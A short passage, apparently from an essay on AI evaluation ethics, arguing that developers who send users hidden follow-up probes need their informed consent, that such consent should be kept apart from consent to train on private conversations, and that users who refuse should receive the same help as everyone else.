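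Hidden probes also need the user's consent. The developer can tell users beforehand that a follow-up may come, what kinds of task it might include and how their answers will be used, without revealing the questions. Agreeing to a follow-up shouldn't count as agreeing to let the developer train on the conversation, which may be about a marriage or an illness. Users should be able to skip any task or withdraw later, and those who refuse should get the same help as everyone else.
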